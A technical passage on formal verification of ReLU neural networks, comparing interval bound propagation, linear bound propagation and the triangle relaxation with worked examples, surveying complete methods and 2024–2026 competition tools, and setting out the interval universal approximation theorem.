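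Each of these steps is exact when its inputs vary independently, but the bounds become loose when the inputs depend on each other. For example, x − x is always 0 on [0, 1], but IBP adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1], because the intervals don't record that both terms come from the same x. On the ramp, IBP finds p in [0, 4] and q in [0, 3], so its bounds on the output are [−3, 4]. An output of 4 would require p = 4 and q = 0 at the same input, but p = 4 only at x = 4, where q = 3.

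For classifiers, Gowal and colleagues remove some of this loss by subtracting one score's last-layer weights from another's before bounding the scores. Suppose two scores are 2h and h, where h is a hidden neuron with interval [0, 1]. Bounding them separately gives [0, 2] and [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2]. Subtracting the weights first reduces the difference to h, which has the correct interval [0, 1]. This works only for the last layer, because the ReLUs prevent weights from being combined this way in earlier layers.

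### Linear bound propagation

A verifier can retain the connection between neurons by bounding each one with linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced one such method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Within a few months, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) published nearly the same method, DeepPoly, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two as mathematically identical.

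Suppose a ReLU has input v, output y and input bounds l ≤ v ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, then y = v, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0. Both cases are linear already, so nothing is lost. If the neuron is unstable, the verifier encloses its graph between two lines:

λv ≤ y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is valid for any slope λ from 0 to 1, and both methods choose whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1, so they choose 1 if u > −l and 0 if u < −l.

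On the ramp, both neurons get slope 1:

x ≤ p ≤ 0.8(x + 1)

x − 1 ≤ q ≤ 0.6(x + 1)

For an upper bound on p − q, the verifier replaces p by its upper line and q, which is subtracted, by its lower line. This gives 0.8(x + 1) − (x − 1) = 1.8 − 0.2x, which is at most 2 on the box. For a lower bound, it uses p's lower line and q's upper line. This gives x − 0.6(x + 1) = 0.4x − 0.6, which is at least −1. The certified interval is therefore [−1, 2], less than half as wide as the one from IBP.

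In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer until only the inputs remain, choosing each line by the sign of the neuron's current coefficient. This is called back-substitution. The result is a linear function a·x + c, and on a box with midpoint m and radii r its smallest value is a·m + c − |a|·r. But the lines for each hidden neuron depend on l and u, so the verifier must first run the same procedure for every neuron in the earlier layers. For k layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a running time proportional to k²n³. In 2018, this was about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

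Back-substitution also gives tighter bounds on the differences between scores, which determine robustness. In Singh and colleagues' example network, the separate bounds on the two outputs are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap and so don't prove which output is larger. Back-substituting the difference gives [1, 4], because a neuron that contributes to both outputs cancels. The difference is therefore always positive, which proves robustness.

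Zhang and colleagues used their bounds to find the certified radius, which is how far each pixel of an image can change before the proof fails. They raised the radius when the proof succeeded and lowered it when the proof failed, until the answer was precise enough. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose upper and lower lines must be parallel. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, a better choice of the lower line alone raised the average certified radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169.

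The same approach works for other activation functions if someone finds valid lines for them. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. For an activation function f and any slope s, the method raises the line sv by the largest value of f(v) − sv on [l, u], so that it lies above the graph. For the ReLU on [−1, 4] with slope 0.8, this gives 0.8v + 0.8, the upper line used above for p. The method also covers GELU and Swish, two smooth functions common in language models, and verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

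### The triangle relaxation

Lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 are both valid for an unstable ReLU, and using both is better than choosing one. The three inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the tightest convex region that encloses the graph of a single unstable ReLU.

Back-substitution cannot keep both lower lines for long. If an expression contains ten unstable neurons with positive coefficients, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose their lower lines, and the number grows again in the next layer. Singh and colleagues give this as the reason for keeping only one line per neuron. The alternative is to leave all the inequalities in place and give them to a linear programming solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. For the ramp, the solver has to maximize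 and then minimize p − q, where

−1 ≤ x ≤ 4

p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ 0.8(x + 1)

q ≥ 0, q ≥ x − 1, q ≤ 0.6(x + 1).

This program is small enough to solve by hand. The maximum requires the largest possible p and the smallest possible q, which gives 0.8(x + 1) − max(0, x − 1). This peaks at 1.6 when x = 1. For the minimum, max(0, x) − 0.6(x + 1) reaches its lowest value, −0.6, at x = 0. The certified bounds are [−0.6, 1.6].

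Solving such a program for every neuron gives more precise bounds, but it took Zhang and colleagues orders of magnitude longer than CROWN. Much of the later work therefore tries to get bounds of this quality without a general-purpose solver. α-CROWN does so by adjusting the slopes λ with gradient steps to tighten the bounds. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without losing soundness.

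On the ramp, tuning the slopes makes the bounds from linear bound propagation as tight as those from the triangle. If the lower line of q has slope 0.8, the upper bound becomes 0.8(x + 1) − 0.8(x − 1) = 1.6 for every x. If the lower line of p has slope 0.6, the lower bound becomes 0.6x − 0.6(x + 1) = −0.6. The upper and lower bounds need different slopes, so the verifier optimizes the slopes separately for each bound.

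### Comparing the bounds

| Method | Bounds for the ramp on [−1, 4] | Width |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−3, 4] | 7 |
| Linear bound propagation, slopes chosen by area | [−1, 2] | 3 |
| Triangle relaxation | [−0.6, 1.6] | 2.2 |
| True range | [0, 1] | 1 |

Given the same input bounds for each neuron, the triangle relaxation is always at least as tight as linear bound propagation, because it includes all of that method's constraints. Constraints that link several neurons can be tighter still. Baader and colleagues (2023) list DeepPoly, a linear bound propagation method, as strictly more precise than IBP if the lower slope is always 0. This ordering no longer holds if the slope is chosen to minimize the relaxation's area. For a single ReLU with input in [−1, 2], the chosen slope is 1, which gives a lower bound of −1, whereas IBP gives the correct value, 0. Since both methods are sound, a verifier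 can run both and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound.

All three methods are exact on a single point. Every input interval then has radius 0, and multiplying by |A| keeps the radii at 0, so IBP computes the network's output. Linear bound propagation and the triangle relaxation lose precision only at unstable neurons, and a neuron with l = u cannot be unstable. An accuracy test runs the network on individual inputs, so it gives no information about how loose the bounds will be on a box.

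For the same reason, linear bound propagation and the triangle relaxation are exact on any box where all neurons are stable. On [2, 3], both neurons of the ramp are active and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1, which both methods return. IBP is still loose there because it subtracts [1, 2] from [2, 3] and gets [0, 2].

### Complete methods

Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network is linear and a linear program gives exact answers. The simplest complete method therefore checks every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The ramp has two neurons, so there are four combinations, but q cannot be active while p is inactive. The other three give outputs of 0 on [−1, 0], x on [0, 1] and 1 on [1, 4], so the range is exactly [0, 1]. With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues observed this growth in practice when they gave networks to ordinary SMT solvers,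 which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic.

Reluplex, their own program, postpones the case analysis. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, and represents each neuron by two variables, v for its input and y for its output. At first these need not satisfy y = R(v). The program repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds or a pair that violates the ReLU, and corrects it. It only occasionally has to split, by assuming that a neuron is active and backtracking if that leads to a contradiction, and many neurons never need a split. Even so, Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest change that alters the label of one input to a network with 300 neurons.

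Mixed-integer solvers use the same cases in a different form. For each unstable neuron, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ ua, y ≤ v − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to equal 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal v. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle. The solver can start from this relaxation and fix the variables one at a time.

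Branch and bound, which Bunel and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018, combines case splitting with the fast methods. The verifier first uses a fast method to compute bounds for the whole box. It stops if the bounds prove the property or if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part. It can split the box itself, by halving the range of one input, or split an unstable neuron into an active and an inactive case. For example, halving the box for x − x halves the width of the IBP bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe PyRAT, a tool that splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. The method is complete when it splits neurons and solves the final linear cases exactly, but the number of subproblems can grow exponentially, and Katz and colleagues proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete.

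Suppose a verifier must prove that the ramp's output stays below 1.2 on [−1, 4]. The triangle's bound of 1.6 is too loose to prove this, so the verifier splits q into two cases. If q is active, then x ≥ 1, both neurons are active and the output is 1. If q is inactive, then x ≤ 1 and the output is p. The input of p now lies in [−1, 1], so p's upper line becomes 0.5(x + 1), which is at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 in both subproblems, which completes the proof.

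This proof works only if the verifier recomputes the input bounds of p after the split. If it keeps the old interval [−1, 4], the upper line stays at 0.8(x + 1) and the bound is still 1.6 in both cases. Verifiers for large networks often keep the old intervals anyway, because a full recomputation is slow. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use a faster method. They shrink the input box using the constraints from each split, then evaluate the stored linear bounds on the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem instead of 10. In some cases it eliminated 96% of the subproblems. They also optimize the neurons' bounds directly on a graphics processor. A commercial linear programming solver was over 880 times slower at this task, even when they limited it to 10 iterations.

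### The tools of 2025 and 2026

The leading verifier is α,β-CROWN. It combines linear bound propagation with optimized slopes (the α) and branch and bound, and uses further adjustable numbers (the β) to account for the constraints from neuron splits. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that the team behind it won its fourth verification competition in a row in 2024. The team won again in 2025 and 2026.

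In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques described above, including linear bounds with optimized slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

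One entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough measure of how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither produces a proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN had one. Still, attacks seem to find most of the violations, while proofs depend much more on the steps taken after the first bounds fail.

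Verifiers still cannot solve some problems within a practical time limit. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties, it timed out on 2,994, including 14% of those for one network. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on linear bounds scale to millions of neurons but usually become less effective as the region grows, because more neurons become unstable.

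The 2026 competition also included problems that target this weakness. A program called Relusplitter takes a network and a property, and turns stable neurons into unstable ones to produce a second network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, a ReLU whose input v always lies between 1 and 3 returns v. The expression 2 + R(v − 2) − R(2 − v) also equals v, but both of its neurons are unstable.

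## 2019 to 2020: accurate networks whose certified bounds are loose

Before Relusplitter, Baader and colleagues used two networks with identical outputs to show why the universal approximation theorem does not guarantee tight bounds from a fast verifier.

Their target is a falling ramp that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x ≥ 1. They give two ReLU networks that compute it exactly. On the box [0, 1], the true range is [0, 1], but IBP returns [0, 3/2] for the first network and [0, 1] for the second. If the output is required to stay between −1/4 and 5/4, both networks meet the requirement, but IBP proves it only for the second.

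Another pair of networks for the same ramp is easy to check by hand:

1 − R(x) + R(x − 1)  and  R(1 − R(x)).

On the box [0, 2], the true range is again [0, 1]. In the first network, R(x) lies in [0, 2] and R(x − 1) in [0, 1], so IBP returns 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. In the second network, 1 − R(x) lies in [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], which is exact.

The second network has exact IBP bounds on every box because it is a chain of steps, each with one varying input, and IBP finds the exact output interval of each such step. In their 2023 paper on convex relaxations, Baader and colleagues use the same nesting to build a rising step of any height. The inner ReLU cuts off values below 0, and the outer one cuts off values above the top of the step.

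A network that gets tight bounds from one verifier may get loose bounds from another. Linear bound propagation with a lower slope of 0 for every unstable neuron returns [−1, 1] for the first network and [0, 1] for the second. With a slope of 1, the results swap. The 2023 paper generalizes this swap. Since R(x) = x + R(−x), every ReLU R(x) can be replaced with x + R(−x), and doing so exchanges the bounds for slope 0 with those for slope 1. The triangle relaxation returns [0, 1] for both ramp networks.

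### Smaller error, wider bounds

The ramp networks have no error at all, so they can't show what happens to the bounds as a network becomes more accurate. The network for the arch x(1 − x) can. With k equal pieces of width h = 1/k, it is

n(x) = (1 − h)R(x) − 2h[R(x − h) + R(x − 2h) + … + R(x − (k − 1)h)],

and its uniform error on [0, 1] is h²/4. The arch has the true range [0, 0.25] on this box, and so does the network if k is even.

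For IBP, the first term lies in [0, 1 − h]. The i-th ReLU in the brackets lies in [0, 1 − ih], and the upper limits of these k − 1 intervals add up to (k − 1)/2. Multiplying by 2h gives (k − 1)h, which is 1 − h. IBP therefore subtracts an interval from an equal one:

[0, 1 − h] − [0, 1 − h] = [−(1 − h), 1 − h].

Ten pieces give [−0.9, 0.9]. As k grows, the error falls to 0 and the bounds widen towards [−1, 1].

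Linear bound propagation gives a better lower bound. The first neuron is stable and equals x. A neuron with its corner at c has input limits −c and 1 − c, so its output lies below the line (1 − c)x and above the line λ(x − c), for any slope λ from 0 to 1. To bound n(x) from below, the verifier replaces each subtracted neuron with its upper line. The slopes of these lines add up to (k − 1)/2, as before, so the lower bound is (1 − h)x − (1 − h)x = 0, which is correct.

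The upper bound depends on the choice of λ. With ten pieces and slope 0 throughout, the subtracted neurons disappear and 0.9x is left, which is at most 0.9. Slope 1 throughout gives 0.9x − 0.2(9x − 4.5) = 0.9(1 − x), which is also at most 0.9. If the verifier instead picks the slope with the smaller area for each neuron, it uses 1 for corners below 0.5 and 0 for corners above. The neuron with its corner at 0.5 is a tie. With slope 0 there, the result is

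0.9x − 0.2[(x − 0.1) + (x − 0.2) + (x − 0.3) + (x − 0.4)] = 0.1x + 0.2,

which is at most 0.3. Slope 1 for the tied neuron also gives 0.3, but slope 1/2 gives exactly 0.25, so a verifier that tunes its slopes can find the true range.

The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, and the larger of the two at each point equals the ReLU. Since the network subtracts all its unstable neurons, the upper bound is the network's maximum, 0.25. The lower bound is 0, as before.

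| Pieces | Uniform error | IBP | Linear bounds, slope 0 throughout | Linear bounds, slopes chosen by area | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | [−0.9, 0.9] | [0, 0.9] | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.25] |
| 100 | 0.000025 | [−0.99, 0.99] | [0, 0.99] | [0, 0.255] | [0, 0.25] |
| 1,000 | 0.00000025 | [−0.999, 0.999] | [0, 0.999] | [0, 0.2505] | [0, 0.25] |

Adding pieces widens the bounds from the first two methods and tightens those from the third. The triangle relaxation is exact in every row, but this depends on the target function. Baader and colleagues proved in 2023 that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds on every box.

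### Rewriting the arch

The IBP bounds of ±0.9 come from the way the network is written. All ten of its neurons switch on from left to right, so the first one climbs to 0.9 at x = 1 and the others have to cancel it. As the 2023 paper explains, the neurons of such a one-input function can face either way, as long as the constant and linear terms are adjusted to match. Building the ten pieces outward from the middle gives

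n(x) = 0.25 − 0.1R(x − 0.5) − 0.2[R(x − 0.6) + … + R(x − 0.9)] − 0.1R(0.5 − x) − 0.2[R(0.4 − x) + … + R(0.1 − x)].

This network also has ten neurons and computes the same function on [0, 1]. The right-facing neurons subtract a total of between 0 and 0.25, and so do the left-facing ones, so IBP returns [−0.25, 0.25]. The output is never negative on [0, 1], so applying one more ReLU to it leaves the function unchanged there and tightens the bounds to [0, 0.25]. These bounds are exact on [0, 1], but IBP is not exact on every smaller box. On [0.4, 0.6], for instance, it returns [0.23, 0.25], while the true range is [0.24, 0.25].

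Yarotsky's deep network for the arch has much looser bounds. On [0, 1], its hat function g(x) = 2R(x) − 4R(x − ½) + 2R(x − 1) has the true range [0, 1], but IBP gives [−2, 2]. With that interval as input, IBP gives [−6, 6] for the second copy of the hat, and then [−22, 22] for the third. The sum of the three, with weights 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, has bounds of about [−1.22, 1.22], whereas the network with one hidden layer and the same eight pieces has bounds of [−0.875, 0.875]. Each further hat divides the uniform error by four and widens the bounds by about 1/3 on each side. With 20 hats, the error is below 10⁻¹² and the bounds are about [−6.9, 6.9].

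Here too, a different formula for the hat removes most of the problem. On [0, 1], the hat also equals

R(1 − R(2x − 1) − R(1 − 2x)).

The outputs of both inner ReLUs lie in [0, 1], so the outer ReLU receives [−1, 1] and returns [0, 1]. Every later copy therefore starts from [0, 1] too. Since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, the certified bounds stay within [0, 1/3] however many hats the network contains.

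### The cancelling pair

These examples concern particular targets, but any network can be given loose IBP bounds. Take a network n on a compact domain, and choose a constant c large enough that x₁ + c is never negative there. For any positive number K, the network

n(x) + K·R(x₁ + c) − K·R(x₁ + c)

has exactly the same outputs as n. This takes only two extra neurons if n has one hidden layer. In a deeper network, further ReLUs can carry the two values to the output unchanged, because the values are never negative.

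Now consider a box on which x₁ runs from a to b. IBP gives each of the two terms the interval [K(a + c), K(b + c)], and subtracting one from the other gives

[−K(b − a), K(b − a)].

If the bounds for n were [l, u], they are now [l − K(b − a), u + K(b − a)]. Each side has moved outward by K times the width of the box in that coordinate. With K = 1,000, the bounds for the ten-piece arch widen from [−0.9, 0.9] to [−1000.9, 1000.9].

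Since K can be arbitrarily large, IBP bounds can be arbitrarily wide even when the uniform error is small. Knowing exactly which function the network computes would not limit their width either, because the pair leaves the function unchanged. The pair widens the bounds on every box except those where x₁ is constant, and a similar pair for another coordinate would widen the bounds on those.

This particular pair has no effect on linear bound propagation or the triangle relaxation. Both neurons are stable, so these methods compute K(x₁ + c) − K(x₁ + c) = 0. To loosen their bounds, the neurons must be unstable. Take one input, the box [−1, 1] and c = 0. The triangle relaxation treats the two copies of R(x) as separate variables, p and q, each of which can lie anywhere between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. The largest value it allows for K(p − q) is therefore the maximum of

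K[(x + 1)/2 − max(0, x)],

which is K/2, at x = 0. By the same argument the smallest value is −K/2. The pair widens the triangle bounds of the whole network by up to K/2 each way, and by the full amount if the rest of the network reaches its own bound at x = 0. With a lower slope fixed at 0 or 1, linear bound propagation can lose up to K each way.

A verifier could remove the exact pair by merging identical neurons before computing any bounds, but a slightly altered pair would remain. If the thresholds of the two copies differ by 10⁻⁶/K, the network's output changes by at most 10⁻⁶, and the IBP bounds are at least as wide as before.

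### Lost dependence and absolute weights

Ordinary networks contain many neurons that depend on the same inputs and partly cancel, even though nobody would add a cancelling pair on purpose. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small steering network. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first minus the second, and it gives the steering angle, which must be at most 20.

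Both neurons are always positive here, so their ReLUs have no effect and the output is x + 2y, which ranges over [6, 16]. IBP bounds the first neuron by [11, 27], the second by [5, 11], and the output by [0, 22]. It does not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs, so its output bounds are too loose to prove a requirement that the network meets.

Shared inputs do not loosen the bounds if their effects have the same sign. IBP computes x + x on [0, 1] as [0, 2], which is exact. Its bounds are also exact for large weights if the inputs are independent, as in 1,000x + 1,000y. The bounds become loose when the effects of a shared input cancel, by an amount that depends on the size of the weights.

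Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, put this into one formula for networks without activation functions. Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices and ε the list of radii of the input box. The radii of the true range and of the IBP bounds are

|W_L ⋯ W₁| ε  and  |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε,

where the bars remove every minus sign. The first expression multiplies the matrices before removing the signs, so opposite terms can cancel. The second removes the signs first, so every term adds to the width. In the steering network, the input radii are 1 and 2. The product of the matrices is (1, 2), which gives a true radius of 1 + 4 = 5. With the minus signs removed first, the product is (3, 4), and the radius is 3 + 8 = 11.

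The two radii of a two-layer network agree on every box only if, for each input and each output, all nonzero products of weights along the paths between them have the same sign. Nonnegative weights satisfy this condition but greatly restrict what a network can compute.

Random weights almost never satisfy it. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the IBP radius, so the steering network has a tightness of 5/11, or about 0.45. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 neurons between them, they find that the ratio of the average radii is 0.056, so the IBP bounds are about 18 times too wide. The ratio falls roughly as one over the square root of the width, and exponentially with depth. By their result, it is at most 0.056³, or about 1/5,700, for six layers. Training changes these figures but does not necessarily improve them. An image classifier that they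 trained against attacks, with 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, had a tightness of only 0.001 on very small boxes.

A network whose layers each rotate the plane by 45 degrees shows how IBP bounds loosen with depth. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, they form a square of radius 1. The first layer tilts this square so that it reaches √2 in each coordinate, and IBP encloses it in an upright square of radius √2. IBP then applies the next rotation to this larger square, including the corners that no input reaches, and the radius becomes 2. After eight layers, every input is back where it started, so the true radius is 1, but the IBP radius is (√2)⁸ = 16.

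Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, analyze this growth, which numerical analysts call the wrapping effect, for random rotations and reflections in n dimensions. Each layer multiplies the IBP radius by about √(2n/π), but the true radius grows by about this factor only once, because several rotations in a row amount to a single rotation. With 100 neurons per layer the factor is about 8, so after five layers the IBP radius is about 32,000 and the true one about 8. To limit this growth, they use affine arithmetic, which represents each neuron as a linear expression in shared variables and adds a new variable for the error at each unstable ReLU. Like linear bound propagation, affine arithmetic is exact on linear layers.

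The amount of lost cancellation can vary from box to box within a single network. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) measure it at a point, for networks with one input and one hidden layer, by multiplying the two weights of each active neuron and adding up the absolute values. They observe that moving in the direction a group of neurons faces can only increase that group's contribution to the sum. In the original ten-piece arch, the sum is 0.9 on the first piece, where only one neuron is active, and 0.9 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.7 on the last. The function's slope is 0.9 on the first piece and −0.9 on the last, so IBP is exact on a small box inside the first piece, but its bounds on a box inside the last piece are three times as wide as the true range. On [0.91, 0.99], for example, the true range is [0.009, 0.081] and IBP returns [−0.063,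 0.153].

For linear bound propagation and the triangle relaxation, absolute weights matter only at unstable neurons. The triangle is tallest at v = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l), or 1/2 for input limits l = −1 and u = 1. A later weight K multiplies that height, which is how the unstable pair produced K/2.

### Splitting the box

Splitting the box, as branch and bound does, can tighten IBP bounds and never loosens them. This follows from a proof by Baader and colleagues that if one box lies inside another, its IBP interval lies inside the other's. In the steering example, splitting the angle's range in half gives the intervals [2, 16] and [6, 20]. Their union, [2, 20], is enough to prove the requirement.

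The number of boxes needed depends on the absolute values of the weights. A linear layer turns radii r into |W|r, and a ReLU never makes an interval wider. So for a network with one output, if every side of the box has width at most w, the IBP bounds are at most A·w apart, where A is the sum of the entries of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|. The ten-piece arch has A = 2.7.

Now cut each side into N equal parts. On each small box, the IBP interval has width at most A·w/N and contains at least one output that the network really produces. It therefore extends beyond the true range by at most A·w/N at either end. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with a total excess of at most 2A·w/N. On the arch, the actual excess is smaller than this guarantee but shrinks at the same rate:

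| Boxes covering [0, 1] | IBP bounds for the ten-piece arch | Excess at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.9, 0.9] | 0.9 and 0.65 |
| 10 | [−0.09, 0.34] | 0.09 |
| 100 | [−0.009, 0.259] | 0.009 |

With d inputs, cutting every side into N parts produces Nᵈ boxes. To guarantee an excess of at most ε at each end, N must be at least A·w/ε, so this method needs about

(A·w/ε)ᵈ

boxes. If A·w/ε is 100, that means 100 boxes for one input, 10 billion for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for an MNIST image. A cancelling pair raises A by 2K, so it also raises this number.

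A well-placed cut helps linear bound propagation and the triangle relaxation more than it helps IBP, because it can make neurons stable. If the ten boxes for the arch meet at its corners, every neuron is stable in every box and both methods return exactly [0, 0.25]. For the unstable pair on [−1, 1], one cut at 0 is enough. IBP still bounds the pair by [−K, K] after that cut, and its bounds shrink only in proportion to the width of the boxes.

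A verifier rarely needs to cut every side of the input box equally. Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, tracks linear bounds through the network where it can and splits the box when they are too loose. It estimates how strongly each input affects the output, multiplies this by the width of that input's range, and halves the range with the largest result. If the output only rises or only falls with some input, checking its two end values is enough. On ACAS Xu, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and within 4 hours it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled in 5 days.

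High-dimensional inputs are harder to certify. On an MNIST network with 98.28% accuracy, ReluVal proved robustness to small pixel changes for 39.4% of 5,000 test images. The network may not have been robust on some of the others, so loose bounds may not explain every failure. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) avoids explicit splitting, which requires a separate verifier call for every small box, by describing the whole region with piecewise linear constraints and calling the verifier once.

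The experiments in *Out of the Shadows* (2025) show a similar difference between benchmarks with few inputs and those with many. Its method refines the input region, which reduced the number of subproblems on every benchmark, and by much more on those with many inputs. This did not save time on ACAS Xu, where plain splitting was already fast. On one of the Collins Aerospace networks for estimating a component's remaining life, the longest step fell from about 2.5 seconds to under 0.1.

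### Why complete verifiers are different

All these examples rely on a verifier that is incomplete. With a complete verifier, the classical theorem is sufficient, as Baader and colleagues note.

For example, a complete verifier can check the four combinations of active and inactive neurons in the unstable pair K·R(x) − K·R(x) on [−1, 1]. If both neurons are active, the difference is Kx − Kx = 0. If both are inactive, it is 0 − 0 = 0. One can be active and the other inactive only at x = 0, where both outputs are 0. The exact range is therefore [0, 0] for every K. A complete verifier also returns [0, 0.25] for the ten-piece arch with or without the pair, though the extra neurons may slow it down.

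## 2019 to 2025: theorems that guarantee accuracy and certifiable bounds together

The network R(1 − R(x)) computes the falling ramp, and IBP computes its exact range on every box. In 2019 nobody knew whether every continuous function can be approximated by a network with similarly tight IBP bounds. Networks trained for certification were much less accurate than ordinary ones, possibly because no network computing a complicated function could have tight IBP bounds. Baader and colleagues ruled out this explanation by proving a stronger version of the universal approximation theorem.

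### The interval theorem

Let f be a continuous target on a compact domain, and let δ be any positive tolerance. The theorem guarantees a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the domain,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here [l, u] is the target's true range on B, n♯(B) is the interval that IBP computes for the network, and ⊆ means "lies inside". A single network must satisfy this on every box in the domain. Wang and colleagues gave the result its usual name in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*.

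The right-hand inclusion means that neither certified bound lies more than δ outside the target's range. The left-hand inclusion means that neither lies more than δ inside it. If the range is narrower than 2δ, the interval on the left is empty, so the left-hand inclusion holds automatically.

If the box is a single point x, the right-hand inclusion becomes f(x) − δ ≤ n(x) ≤ f(x) + δ, which is the classical theorem.

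The left-hand inclusion follows from this, because a uniform error of at most δ keeps the endpoints of the network's true range within δ of the target's, and sound bounds contain the network's true range. The difficult part of the theorem is therefore keeping the certified bounds from being too wide.

The bounds are sound for the network, but they might not contain the target's whole range. If IBP gives an upper bound of 1.2 on the network's output over a box, the target is at most 1.2 + δ there.

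### Slices, grid boxes and bumps

The proof constructs the network explicitly. It first cuts the target f into N horizontal slices of height δ/2. The levels ξ₀, ξ₁, …, ξ_N rise in steps of δ/2 from the minimum of f on the domain to its maximum. (If the steps don't fit exactly, a slightly smaller δ will do.) Slice k is the part of f between ξ_k and ξ_{k+1}. It is 0 where f is below the slice and δ/2 where f is above it. Adding all the slices to ξ₀ gives back f.

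The network has the same form,

n(x) = ξ₀ + (δ/2)·(n₀(x) + n₁(x) + … + n_{N−1}(x)),

where each subnetwork n_k imitates one slice and has outputs between 0 and 1. Each subnetwork clips its output, so IBP never returns anything outside [0, 1] for it. A single slice can therefore add at most δ/2 to the error of either bound.

The next step is to lay a grid with spacing 1/M over the inputs, where M is a whole number large enough that the target changes by at most δ/2 whenever no coordinate changes by more than 1/M. Such an M exists because the target is uniformly continuous. A grid box is a box with its corners on the grid.

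For each grid box that it needs, the network has a bump, which equals 1 on the grid box and falls to 0 before the next grid points. With one input and the grid interval [a, b], the bump is

R(min{T(4M(x − a) + 1), T(4M(b − x) + 1)}),

where T(t) = 1 − R(1 − t) replaces every value above 1 with 1. The first ramp drops below 1 to the left of a, and the second drops below 1 to the right of b. With m inputs there are 2m ramps, two for each coordinate.

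The minimum also has to come from ReLUs. Baader and colleagues use

min(x, y) = ½[R(x + y) − R(−x − y) − R(x − y) − R(y − x)],

and combine more than two values in pairs. IBP is loose on this formula. If x lies in [−1, 1] and y is always −1, the minimum is always −1, but IBP returns [−2, 0]. When one value is at most d and the other at most 1, the upper bound can rise as far as the midpoint between d and 1. This is why the ramps are so steep. A slope of M would bring a ramp to 0 at the next grid point, and IBP could then pull the bound back above 0. With slope 4M, the ramp is at −3 there, the bound on the minimum is at most −1, and the outer ReLU turns it into exactly 0. More inputs require more rounds of pairing, so the construction makes the ramps steeper still.

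As a result, IBP returns exactly [1, 1] for a bump on any box inside the bump's grid box, and exactly [0, 0] on any box that avoids the grid box and its neighboring grid points. On every other box, it returns an interval within [0, 1].

To choose the bumps for slice k, we take every box on which the target is at least ξ_{k+2} and replace it with the smallest grid box around it. This gives a finite list, since there are only finitely many grid boxes. The subnetwork n_k adds up the bumps for these grid boxes and clips the sum at 1.

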